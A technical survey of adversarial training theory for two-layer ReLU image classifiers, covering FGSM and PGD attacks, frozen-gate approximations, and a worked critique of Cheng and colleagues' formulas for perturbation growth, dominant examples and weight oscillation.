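# Two-layer ReLU models of adversarial training and what they predict about deep networks

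## Why adversarial training is studied in two-layer networks

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its error on a set of examples. Before each adjustment, adversarial training alters the examples, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible, then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered examples.

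Adversarial training addresses a weakness that image classifiers share with much simpler models. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The classifier GoogLeNet had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and it labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. They argued that this happens because networks behave too much like linear functions. If a weight vector has n entries of average magnitude m, changing every input coordinate by ε can change the output by εmn, which grows with n even though the change to each pixel stays the same size.

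Adversarially trained deep networks are hard to analyse exactly, so much of the theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer (two layers, counting the output). These are easier to analyse, but much of the difficulty remains.

### The min-max objective and the attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form:

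min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, L is the loss (the measure of error that training lowers), and E is the average over the data. S is the set of allowed perturbations δ. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. A small value of the whole expression guarantees that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much, provided that the inner maximisation has actually been solved.

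S is commonly defined by either an ℓ∞ budget, which lets each coordinate of the input change by at most ε, or an ℓ2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. The same ε allows much larger changes under the ℓ∞ budget when the input has many coordinates, because changing n coordinates by ε each gives δ a Euclidean length of ε√n.

In practice the inner maximisation is approximate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as linear around x and takes one step:

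x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it applies a projection Π, which moves the point back to the nearest allowed one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an evaluator can restart it many times. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network's error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in the inner loop and reached a robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack) of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

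There is no proof that PGD finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested it experimentally by running PGD on several test images from 100,000 random starting points. The end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees, yet their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, but argued that gradient-based methods would have trouble finding them. This is decent evidence about gradient attacks, but it is not enough for a theorist who wants to write down what training does, because the perturbation has no formula.

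### A linear classifier has an exact answer

The formula exists for linear classifiers. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the classifier computes a score w·x + b. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability for the class +1, and the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). This loss depends on the input only through the margin y(w·x + b) and rises as the margin falls, so the attack maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

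A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ, a sum with one term y wᵢδᵢ for each coordinate. Under an ℓ∞ budget no term can go below −ε|wᵢ|, and the choice δᵢ = −ε y sign(wᵢ) reaches that value in every coordinate at once. The margin falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. So the inner maximisation drops out and training minimises the average of

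log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(Goodfellow and colleagues put the label in front of the whole bracket, which gives the right sign only for y = +1. The version here holds for both labels.) Under an ℓ2 budget, the same argument gives a fall of ε times the Euclidean length of w.

For w = (1, −0.5), b = 0, x = (0.4, 0.2), y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the clean margin is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30. The ℓ1 norm of w is 1.5, so the attack can reduce the margin by at most 0.15. Moving x to (0.3, 0.3) achieves this, giving a margin of 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. The probability of the correct class drops from 57.4% to 53.7%. FGSM finds this perturbation in its single step, and PGD cannot improve on it.

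For a linear model, the term ε‖w‖₁ in the formula resembles ℓ1 weight decay. But weight decay adds its penalty to the cost, while adversarial training applies the penalty inside the loss. The adversarial penalty therefore fades once the margin is large enough for the loss to flatten, whereas weight decay continues to shrink the weights. The difference was large on MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on a network's first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the model stuck at over 5% training error.

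### What one hidden layer breaks

Linear models benefit little from adversarial training because, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, they cannot stay constant near each training point and still give different outputs to different points. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any function that does this if the layer is wide enough. It is therefore the smallest standard model in which adversarial training could fully succeed, which is one good reason to study it.

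The usual form has m hidden neurons with input weights wⱼ, biases bⱼ and output weights aⱼ:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A sigmoid turns f(x) into a probability, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). The gate gⱼ(x) of neuron j is 1 if wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the activation pattern is the list of all m gates for a given input. With gates the network reads

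f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ(x) (wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The network f is linear in x wherever the pattern stays the same. Each neuron's gate changes at one flat boundary, and these boundaries cut the input space into cells. A standard bound, restated in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024), is that m neurons in d input dimensions create at most 2ᵐ cells, and at most on the order of mᵈ.

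The worst-case formula for linear models can fail for a ReLU network with only two neurons, because a perturbation can leave the linear region that contains x. Let f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), with x = (0.3, −0.05) and y = +1, and let each coordinate change by up to ε = 0.1. At x only the first neuron is active, so f(x) = 0.30 and f equals x₁ nearby. If the activation pattern stayed fixed, the worst case would lower x₁ by 0.1 and give 0.20. But the attack can also raise x₂ to 0.05, which activates the second neuron and subtracts another 0.05, so the true worst case is 0.15.

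FGSM misses the worst case because the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero at x, so it leaves x₂ unchanged and stops at 0.20. PGD started at x does the same for any number of steps. A random start helps only if it lands where x₂ is positive. A uniform start puts x₂ between −0.15 and 0.05, so this happens one time in four, and ten restarts still miss the worst case about 6% of the time.

Fixing the gates can also overestimate how far the output falls. For f(x) = ReLU(x₁) at x₁ = 0.05 with the same budget, the fixed-gate calculation gives a worst case of −0.05, but the neuron switches off when x₁ reaches 0, so the true worst case is 0. The fixed-gate value is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one.

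The linear formula is exact if no allowed perturbation can flip any neuron's gate. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size at most ε can change the input of neuron j by at most ε‖wⱼ‖₁, so the gate cannot flip if |wⱼ·x + bⱼ| is larger than that. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron meets this condition (0.3 > 0.1) and the second does not (0.05 < 0.1).

### What depth adds

Brute force can always find the true worst case of a two-layer network. Because f is linear within each cell, the search there is a linear programme, which fast algorithms can solve. The answer is the worst result over all the cells that the budget touches, but there can be too many cells to search. The 2017 paper that introduced *Reluplex*, an algorithm for proving properties of ReLU networks, showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case in reasonable time.

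Froese and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network's output over a set of inputs is intractable in the worst case even with two layers and a single output, for any input set with an interior. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why with a construction based on a graph. Each node i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each edge between i and j adds ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|, to the output. The sum reaches its maximum at a point where every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and that maximum is the greatest number of edges that a division of the nodes into two groups can cut. For a triangle the number is 2, but finding it for large graphs is a classic hard problem. The inputs fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point with all coordinates 0.5, so maximising the sum is exactly the inner maximisation of adversarial training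 for an example at that point with label −1.

Soltanalian added random noise to every weight and proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no exact method can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The difficulty therefore does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The theorem does not show whether networks produced by ordinary training are hard, and they may well be easier.

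So what does depth add? With biases left out, a network with L hidden layers computes

f(x) = a · D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x

where each Wₗ is a matrix of weights and each Dₗ is a diagonal matrix with that layer's gates on the diagonal. In the first hidden layer, the test for whether a gate can flip takes one line per neuron. The input of a neuron in the second hidden layer is itself the output of a two-layer network, and to find out how far a perturbation can push it one has to solve the hard problem just described, once per neuron. Approximation also suffers. Froese and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that, with no limit on the number of layers, even an approximate answer is hard to compute.

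The training dynamics (the path that the weights follow) are also harder to analyze in deep networks, for a related reason. In a two-layer network with fixed output weights and gates, f is linear in the hidden weights. In a deep network, f still involves a product of L weight matrices even if every gate is fixed, so the gradient for each matrix contains all the others and no layer's path can be solved alone. Adversarial training adds a further difficulty because each weight update changes the perturbations on which the next update depends. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent on FGSM examples does not account for how the attack will change in response.

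### How far exact solutions reach

The first exact results on adversarial training were for linear models, which have no ReLU gates. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the clean and adversarial errors of linear regression on Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples and parameters grow in proportion. It finds that adversarial training lowers the clean error when there are fewer examples than parameters and raises it when data are plentiful. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derives both errors for linear classifiers in terms of the solution to eight coupled equations. It also identifies directions in the data that training can defend without losing accuracy.

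Both results describe the end point of training. Exact solutions for the path of training currently seem to extend only as far as single-index models, which consist of one linear unit followed by a nonlinearity. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyzes how these models train under stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh example at every step and data from a mixture of two Gaussian clusters. As in the linear case, the analysis is possible because a perturbation with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change w·x by at most ε‖w‖, which reduces the search for an attack from thousands of dimensions to one. As the input dimension grows, the error under attack converges to the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations, which can be solved numerically.

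For least-squares regression Sabelli gets more. If R is the ordinary error (half the mean squared error), the error under attack is

R + ε√(2/π) ‖w‖ √(2R) + (ε²/2) ‖w‖²

Training on the adversarial error behaves like training on the ordinary error R with a learning rate and a penalty on ‖w‖² that both change during training. If the ratio of ‖w‖ to √(2R) converges, the weights end at the solution of a ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed penalty on ‖w‖². With noiseless labels, uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and a very small learning rate, the weights reach their true values for attack sizes ε up to about 0.80, as if there were no attack. They shrink when ε is between 0.80 and about 1.25, and go to zero when it is larger. Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the optimum, although one does for ordinary noiseless least squares.

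This describes the training process in detail, but only for a single linear unit, where the attack has one direction to push along. With several hidden neurons, the attack has to trade off several directions, and gates flip as it moves the input, which caused the failure in the two-neuron example.

### The usual simplifications

Theorists have to make simplifying assumptions to prove anything about the two-layer case. The most common is to "freeze the gates," which can mean three different things.

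The gates can be frozen by assuming that the activation pattern at x also holds at x + δ. This makes f linear in δ, so the worst perturbation has a closed formula, with Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ(x) wⱼ in place of w. The idea is older than the theory of adversarial training. The *Reluplex* paper describes earlier verification work that considered only input regions small enough for every ReLU to stay on or off, which made the problem convex but the answer approximate.

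The gates can be frozen during training, so that each training input keeps its initial activation pattern however the weights move. If the output weights are also fixed, f is linear in the hidden weights and the loss is convex in them, so there are no bad local minima. Very wide networks nearly satisfy the frozen-gate assumption because each of their weights barely moves, a regime known as lazy training.

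The gates can also be chosen in advance by a rule that does not involve the trained weights. For example, neuron j can be on whenever uⱼ·x > 0 for some fixed vector uⱼ. The training problem is then convex without approximation, but the model is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and a perturbation of x can still flip its gates.

None of the three implies the others. A proof may assume that the gates change under the attack but stay fixed during training, or the reverse, and its conclusions apply to real networks only as far as that assumption holds for them.

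The other simplifications are easier to state:

- Fixed output layer. Only the hidden weights train, which removes the product of two trained quantities and leaves one set of weights to follow.
- Smoothed or cubed ReLU. Rounding off the kink at zero gives a gradient without jumps. Cubing the positive part also makes the gradient grow with a neuron's activation, so a neuron that starts slightly ahead on some feature pulls away from the rest, and a proof can track it.
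- Very large width. Random fluctuations between neurons average out, and in the lazy regime the network behaves like a kernel method, a kind of model whose training is well understood.
- Artificial data. The theorist decides which directions carry the label and how easily an attack can disturb them. The model of Tanner and colleagues, for example, splits the input into blocks and sets the variance, the vulnerability and the relevance of each block separately.
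- Restricted attacks. If the attack is a single gradient step, or may only act along certain directions, there is an explicit expression for the perturbation at every step of training.
- Sigmoid in place of softmax. With two classes and a sigmoid the attack has one score to lower. A softmax over many classes has a weight vector for each class, and as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, a single perturbation usually cannot line up with all of them, so the simple ε‖w‖₁ formula has no direct counterpart.

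## Formulas derived with the activation pattern held fixed

If an attack leaves the activation pattern unchanged, the network's output is linear in the perturbation, which makes it possible to derive a formula for each step of the attack. To explain why adversarial training is harder to optimise than ordinary training, Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) did this for multi-step attacks in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* They then worked out how one weight update on the attacked example differs from one on the original. They concluded that the perturbation grows exponentially with the number of steps, that a few examples with unconfident predictions and large gradients dominate the updates, and that the weights therefore tend to oscillate.

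These results are stated for ReLU networks of any depth. For a two-layer network with a sigmoid output, the same assumptions lead to a problem that can be solved exactly, and the solution supports only some of the predictions.

### The attack and the two assumptions

The attack starts at x and takes T steps of size α along the gradient of the loss:

δ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = δ⁽ᵗ⁾ + α ∇ₓL(x + δ⁽ᵗ⁾, y), with δ⁽⁰⁾ = 0

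Unlike PGD, it has no projection and uses the raw gradient instead of its sign (or, for an ℓ2 budget, the gradient divided by its length). Cheng and colleagues justify dropping the budget by saying that people often train on weak perturbations that have not reached the budget.

Their Assumption 1 is that the perturbation does not significantly change the gates. The score z(x), the network's output before the sigmoid, is then approximately w·x + b. For a two-layer network, w is the frozen-gate sum Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ(x) wⱼ. They make the assumption because they regard gate changes during an attack as "chaotic and unpredictable for analysis", and they rely on experiments to show that the assumption does little harm. They give no condition on the weights or the perturbation budget under which it holds. In the two-neuron example, a single flipped gate changed the worst case by a quarter.

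Assumption 2 reduces classification with many classes to classification with two. A softmax gives the top class the probability

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(z₂ − z₁) + e^(z₃ − z₁) + …)

where z₁ is the highest class score, z₂ the next, and so on. If the runner-up is far ahead of the rest, the later terms are negligible and p₁ is close to a sigmoid of the single number z = z₁ − z₂.

The approximation's accuracy depends on how many other classes there are and how far they trail the runner-up. With ten classes scoring 5, 3 and eight zeros, the softmax gives the top class 84% and the sigmoid gives it 88%. If the eight zeros were 2 instead, the softmax would give 65% and the sigmoid would still give 88%. The runner-up also has to stay the same throughout the attack, but a perturbation can raise a third class above it. Cheng and colleagues prove the approximation under the stated condition, but they do not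 report how often trained networks meet it.

### The perturbation, step by step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x, and H for the matrix of second derivatives there, the input Hessian. (These g's are gradients, whereas gⱼ(x) is a gate.) The central approximation is that the gradient changes linearly as the input moves:

∇ₓL(x + δ, y) ≈ g + Hδ

The first step of the attack moves the input by αg. At the new point the gradient is g + αHg, so the next step moves the input by α(I + αH)g, where I is the identity matrix. Each later step is the previous one multiplied by (I + αH), so step t moves the input by α(I + αH)^(t−1) g. The sum of the T steps is a geometric series.

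The series is easiest to read in terms of the eigenvectors of H, which are the directions that H stretches without turning. Let vᵢ be the eigenvectors, λᵢ the factors by which H stretches them (the eigenvalues), and γᵢ = g·vᵢ the part of the gradient that lies along each. Then the perturbation after T steps is approximately

δ ≈ Σᵢ [((1 + αλᵢ)^T − 1) / λᵢ] γᵢ vᵢ

and the gradient of the loss at the end point is Σᵢ (1 + αλᵢ)^T γᵢ vᵢ. Now let the steps become infinitely many and infinitely small while their product β = αT, the strength of the attack, stays fixed. The factor (1 + αλᵢ)^T becomes exp(βλᵢ):

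δ ≈ Σᵢ [(exp(βλᵢ) − 1) / λᵢ] γᵢ vᵢ

For example, with eigenvalues of 2 and 1 and a strength of 3, the gradient grows by a factor of about 403 along the first eigenvector and 20 along the second. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a weak attack follows the gradient, that a strong attack turns towards the top eigenvector, and that the perturbation and the gradient grow exponentially with the number of steps.

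### What the formula implies for a weight update

The analysis moves from the attack to training by calculating how a single step of gradient descent on one example, with learning rate η, changes g̃, the gradient of the score with respect to the input. The length of g̃ measures how sensitive the score is to the input, so it should be small in a robust network. Under Assumption 1, g̃ equals w.

Let h be the vector of inputs to the hidden neurons and g̃ₕ the gradient of the score with respect to h. In a two-layer network ‖g̃ₕ‖² is the sum of aⱼ² over the active neurons. Let p be the probability of the correct class. The first derivative of the loss with respect to the score, g_z, then has size 1 − p, and the second derivative is H_z = p(1 − p). The formula also needs the quantity

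A = β H_z ‖g̃‖²

If Δg̃ is the change in g̃ that adversarial training makes beyond ordinary training, and Δg̃_ord is the change that ordinary training makes, Theorem 3 states that

g̃·Δg̃ = (e^A − 1) g̃·Δg̃_ord − (η g_z² ‖g̃ₕ‖² / H_z)(e^(2A) − e^A)

A negative value means that adversarial training shortens g̃ more than ordinary training does. The last term is never positive, so it can only lower the value. The term before it multiplies the effect of ordinary training, whether that shortens or lengthens g̃.

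The prediction about dominant examples comes from the exponentials. A is large when ‖g̃‖ and H_z are large, and H_z reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, where the network is least confident. Cheng and colleagues infer that a few examples with unconfident predictions and large gradients dominate adversarial training, and that their dominance grows exponentially with attack strength.

The proof also assumes that a certain matrix built from the weights between the input and the layer is invertible. This is impossible if the layer has more outputs than the input has coordinates, and a convolutional layer with 32 filters can have more than 20,000 outputs on an MNIST image of 784 pixels. For deeper layers, the proof also treats the product of all the earlier weight matrices as a single matrix that training adjusts directly, which is correct only for the first hidden layer. The two-layer case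 has only one hidden layer, so it avoids this problem, and it doesn't need the invertibility assumption either, as explained next.

### With one score there is only one direction

In the appendix Cheng and colleagues prove that, with a sigmoid output and frozen gates, the input Hessian is

H = H_z g̃ g̃ᵀ

This matrix has rank one: it sends every input to a multiple of g̃. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is H_z‖g̃‖², and the matching eigenvector points along g̃. The gradient of the loss is g_z g̃, which lies on the same line. Every γᵢ except one is therefore zero, and the sum over eigenvectors collapses to

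δ ≈ g̃ · g_z (e^A − 1) / (H_z ‖g̃‖²)

The attack therefore moves along the gradient from the first step to the last, and the gradient points in the same direction as the top eigenvector. The claim that strong attacks concentrate on a few top eigenvectors is trivially true here, because the attack has only one possible direction. This matters for Theorem 3, which is proved in exactly this setting.

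The claim could be nontrivial for a full softmax. With c classes and a fixed activation pattern, the input Hessian can have rank up to c − 1, which is nine for MNIST, and the attack could then turn from the gradient towards the top eigenvector. But Assumption 2 rules this out before the analysis of training starts.

The collapse to one direction makes Theorem 3 easy to check. Substituting the formula for δ into the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden weights gives the theorem in a few lines, without inverting a matrix. The algebra is correct, given the linear approximation to the gradient.

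### The slope of the loss cannot keep growing

The exponential comes from that approximation. Frozen gates make the score linear in the perturbation, but the loss is still log(1 + e^(−M)), where M = y z is the margin. The slope of this loss with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^M), which rises towards 1 as the margin falls but never exceeds 1. An exponential law for the gradient must eventually exceed that limit.

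No approximation is necessary here. As the attack's steps shrink to zero, the margin falls at the rate ‖g̃‖²/(1 + e^M) per unit of β. Solving this differential equation from a starting margin M₀ gives

M + e^M = M₀ + e^(M₀) − β‖g̃‖²

When M₀ = 2, the network gives the correct class a probability of 88%. If ‖g̃‖² is also 1, the right-hand side is 9.389 − β. Because g̃ has length 1, the perturbation's length equals the fall in the margin.

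| Attack strength β | Slope, linearised | Slope, exact | Length of δ, linearised | Length of δ, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 1.00 | 74.6 | 32.6 |

The linearised law makes the slope grow too slowly at first and far too fast later. When the margin reaches zero and the label flips, at β = 8.4, the true slope is 0.50 but the linearised slope is 0.29. The true slope grows at the rate H_z‖g̃‖², where H_z starts at 0.105, rises to 0.25 at the decision boundary and then falls towards zero. The formula of Cheng and colleagues keeps H_z at 0.105 throughout.

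The prediction about dominant examples is less accurate than the prediction about growth. Before any attack, the loss slope of an unconfident example with a margin of 0.5 is 21 times that of a confident one with a margin of 4. If both have ‖g̃‖² = 1, the linearised law raises this ratio to about 125,000 at β = 40. On the exact path the ratio falls to about 17, and by β = 100 both slopes are essentially 1. A strong attack therefore evens out differences in confidence. Differences in ‖g̃‖ persist, because the margin falls faster for an example with a larger gradient, but the fall is at most β‖g̃‖², which is linear in the attack strength.

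The exact path also settles when an update makes the network less sensitive. In a two-layer network without biases, a step on the attacked example changes g̃ along its own direction by

η ‖g̃ₕ‖² M′ / (1 + e^(M′))

where M′ is the margin after the attack. The sign is the sign of M′. The step lengthens g̃ as long as the attacked example is still on the correct side, and shortens it only once the attack has flipped the label. The linearised formulas contain the same switch, though they put it at β = 9.7 in the example where the exact value is 8.4. So Cheng and colleagues' statement that adversarial training tends to shrink the gradient needs a condition, which is that the attack succeeds.

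### Budgets and normalised steps

Attacks ordinarily have a budget. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε with the gates frozen, projected steps along g̃ stop at length ε, where the margin has fallen by ε‖g̃‖, and further steps change nothing. The number of steps therefore matters only until the attack reaches the boundary of the ε-ball. In Cheng and colleagues' training runs, the PGD attack takes 20 steps of ε/10 each, so it reaches the boundary in ten steps if the gates stay fixed.

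To cover ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, they rescale the perturbation above to a length C, which they take to be proportional to the number of steps, rather than deriving new formulas. This is accurate for ℓ2 attacks with a single score, because each step has the same length and direction. For ℓ∞ attacks, the direction is wrong. In the earlier linear example with w = (1, −0.5) and ε = 0.1, a perturbation along the gradient that stays within the budget moves the coordinates by 0.1 and 0.05, and lowers the margin by 0.125 when a reduction of 0.15 is possible.

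With the rescaled perturbation, Theorem 5 replaces the factor e^A − 1 by C(e^A − 1)/‖δ‖. Cheng and colleagues estimate that for strong attacks ‖δ‖ grows like exp(β‖g̃‖² g_z²), and conclude that the influence of an example grows like exp(β‖g̃‖²(H_z − g_z²)). This exponent is largest when the correct class has a probability of 75%, so they predict that examples classified with moderate confidence dominate, and that the imbalance between examples is milder than without rescaling.

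Their own lemma about the Hessian contradicts the estimate. The eigenvalue that controls the growth of δ is H_z‖g̃‖², and the estimate has g_z²‖g̃‖² in its place. With the correct eigenvalue the exponentials cancel:

C(e^A − 1) / ‖δ‖ = C p ‖g̃‖

The strength β drops out, and the remaining dependence on gradient length and confidence is not exponential. Standard adversarial training uses normalised steps, so the theory, applied consistently, does not predict that a few examples will come to dominate it exponentially.

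### Oscillating weights

The argument about oscillation is based on how gradient descent behaves on a quadratic loss. With curvature c and learning rate η, a step overshoots the minimum if ηc is above 1, and the overshoots grow if ηc is above 2. If adversarial training increases the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, the weights are more likely to oscillate.

Cheng and colleagues expand the loss on the attacked example to second order in the change the perturbation makes to h. For the weights Wᵢ attached to input coordinate i, they find a quadratic term with curvature proportional to δᵢ² Hₕ, where Hₕ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to h at the clean input. In their account δ grows exponentially, so the curvature does too. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian increases.

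The expansion treats h as fixed while the weights change, although h depends on them. Differentiating the loss directly, with the perturbation held fixed, gives a curvature proportional to (xᵢ + δᵢ)² H_z, where H_z is evaluated at the attacked example. If the attack moves a confident example to the decision boundary, H_z rises to 0.25, from 0.105 for a starting margin of 2 or from 0.018 for a starting margin of 4. If the attack pushes the example far past the boundary, H_z falls to almost zero and the loss becomes nearly linear in the weights. This is a decent argument that moderate attacks sharpen the loss, and it does not depend on exponential growth.

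The analysis above holds the perturbation fixed while the weights change. In real training the attack responds to every update, which may itself cause oscillation. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020), which analyses how gradient attacks find adversarial examples in two-layer networks near the start of training, raises the possibility that first-order methods end up cycling. It also predicts that attacks will converge more slowly late in training, because the loss approaches zero and its gradient with respect to the perturbation shrinks too. The exact path above behaves the same way, since an attack on a very confident example starts with a slope close to zero.

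### The checks on sixteen small networks

Cheng and colleagues tested the formulas on sixteen networks they trained adversarially on MNIST. Five were fully connected, with one to five layers of 200 neurons. Five were convolutional, with one to five convolutional layers of 32 filters and a fully connected layer on top. The other six were versions of these with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The "2-layer" fully connected network is the two-layer network of this report.

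For each network they ran the attack, measured the actual perturbation δ*, and computed the mean relative error ‖δ* − δ‖/‖δ*‖ of the infinite-step formula. They ran four versions of the attack, using either cross-entropy or squared-error loss, with the gates either free to change or fixed at their values for the clean input.

They tested Theorem 3 in the same way, using only squared error and comparing the two sides of the equation after a single weight update. The table gives their errors for the fully connected networks when cross-entropy was used for the perturbation.

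| Network | Perturbation, gates forced | Perturbation, gates free | Theorem 3, gates forced | Theorem 3, gates free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.024 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.027 |
| 3 layers | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.026 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.091 |
| 4 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.027 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.27 |
| 5 layers | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.009 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.041 |
| 3 layers, skip connections | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.035 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.034 |
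| 4 layers, skip connections | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.049 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 |
| 5 layers, skip connections | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.055 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.039 |

Forcing the gates to stay fixed makes the formulas nearly perfect, and letting them change costs a few per cent for the perturbation. In the two-layer network the error rises by a factor of about 1,700, from almost nothing to 2.4%. Gate changes are therefore the main source of error in these tests, and the error they cause is small. That is real support for Assumption 1 at the attack strengths used here. (The one-layer network, a linear classifier, has the same error of about 0.05% whether the gates are forced or free, as it should.)

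However, the tests of Theorem 3 provide little evidence about the exponential law because they all use squared error. Squared error has a constant second derivative, so when the activation pattern is held fixed, the linear approximation to its gradient is exact and the gradient grows exponentially. The saturation that limits this growth under cross-entropy cannot occur.

The cross-entropy tests of the perturbation could have revealed saturation, but their attacks seem to have been too weak to reach it. For small A and a confident example, the linearised length of the perturbation is less than the exact length by a fraction of roughly A²/6. An error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ then corresponds to an A of about 0.01 for a typical example, where e^A is almost equal to its linear approximation, 1 + A. In the worked example above, the error is already 6% at β = 5, where A is 0.52.

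For Theorem 3, the mean relative error over all sixteen networks is 0.097. The error was 0.02 on the two-layer convolutional network, but 0.26 and 0.27 on some three-layer and four-layer networks. The mean also leaves out the worst cases. When gates changed, the denominator came close to zero on some examples and the measure became unstable, so Cheng and colleagues computed the error on the 90% of examples where theory and measurement agreed best. Dropping examples because of their error makes a theory look better than it is, and the dropped examples are the ones on which gates changed, which is the case that the assumption excludes. The result shows that the formula describes most updates of this kind fairly well, but not how badly it fails on the rest.

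### The plots for AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18

The other experiments used AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, again on MNIST. To check exponential growth, Cheng and colleagues trained these networks in the ordinary way and attacked them without a perturbation budget. The raw-gradient attack took 500 steps of 0.02, a total strength of β = 10, and they ran ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks for comparison. They plotted the lengths of the perturbation and the gradient against the step count, divided by the number of steps the attack needed to succeed on that example. For the raw-gradient attack, both curves rose roughly exponentially.

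The exact law is also consistent with a gradient that rises steeply until the attack succeeds. In the worked example, the true slope grows from 0.12 to 0.50 before the label flips, faster than the linearised law predicts. Telling the two laws apart would require continuing the attack well past the flip to see whether the gradient levels off. In deep networks it might not level off even then, because ReLU gates that switch can change g̃.

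The experiments on dominant examples used AlexNet and VGG-11 trained against the 20-step PGD attack. Cheng and colleagues attacked each example with 100 raw-gradient steps and recorded how much the attack changed the weight gradient. Examples with larger H_z, H_z‖g̃‖² and A produced larger changes. After attacks of 100, 150 and 200 steps, the average change over all examples pointed in nearly the same direction as the changes from examples with large A.

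Because H_z and g̃ change during a real attack, they measured A by recomputing both at every step and adding up the contributions. With frozen gates and small steps, this sum exactly equals the logarithm of the ratio between the loss slope after the attack and the slope before it. It can never exceed log(1 + e^(M₀)), a limit that is higher for confident examples. The plots therefore come close to showing that an attack changes the update most where it steepens the loss most, which is true with or without the exponential law. The result about directions follows partly from the result about sizes, because the longest vectors in a set have the most influence on the direction of their average.

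For oscillation, they trained AlexNet and VGG-11 in the ordinary way and attacked the examples with 20 ℓ2 steps of size 0.2. They then moved each layer's weights by a distance of 0.001, once using the clean example and once using the attacked one. The weight gradient changed much more per unit of movement on the attacked examples. The H_z argument predicts this for a network that already fits its training data, because the loss has almost no curvature at confidently classified clean examples and a lot at attacked examples near the boundary. The experiment measures curvature at one point and does not directly test whether weights oscillate during adversarial training.

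### What remains untested and how later work used the formulas

All these experiments use MNIST, whose images are simple and easy to tell apart. The tests of Theorem 3 compare single weight updates on fixed networks. None tests the formulas over a whole training run, where small errors can accumulate and gates change between updates as well as within an attack. The formulas also describe attacks with no limit on perturbation size. None of the experiments checks whether the examples that the theory singles out affect robust accuracy.

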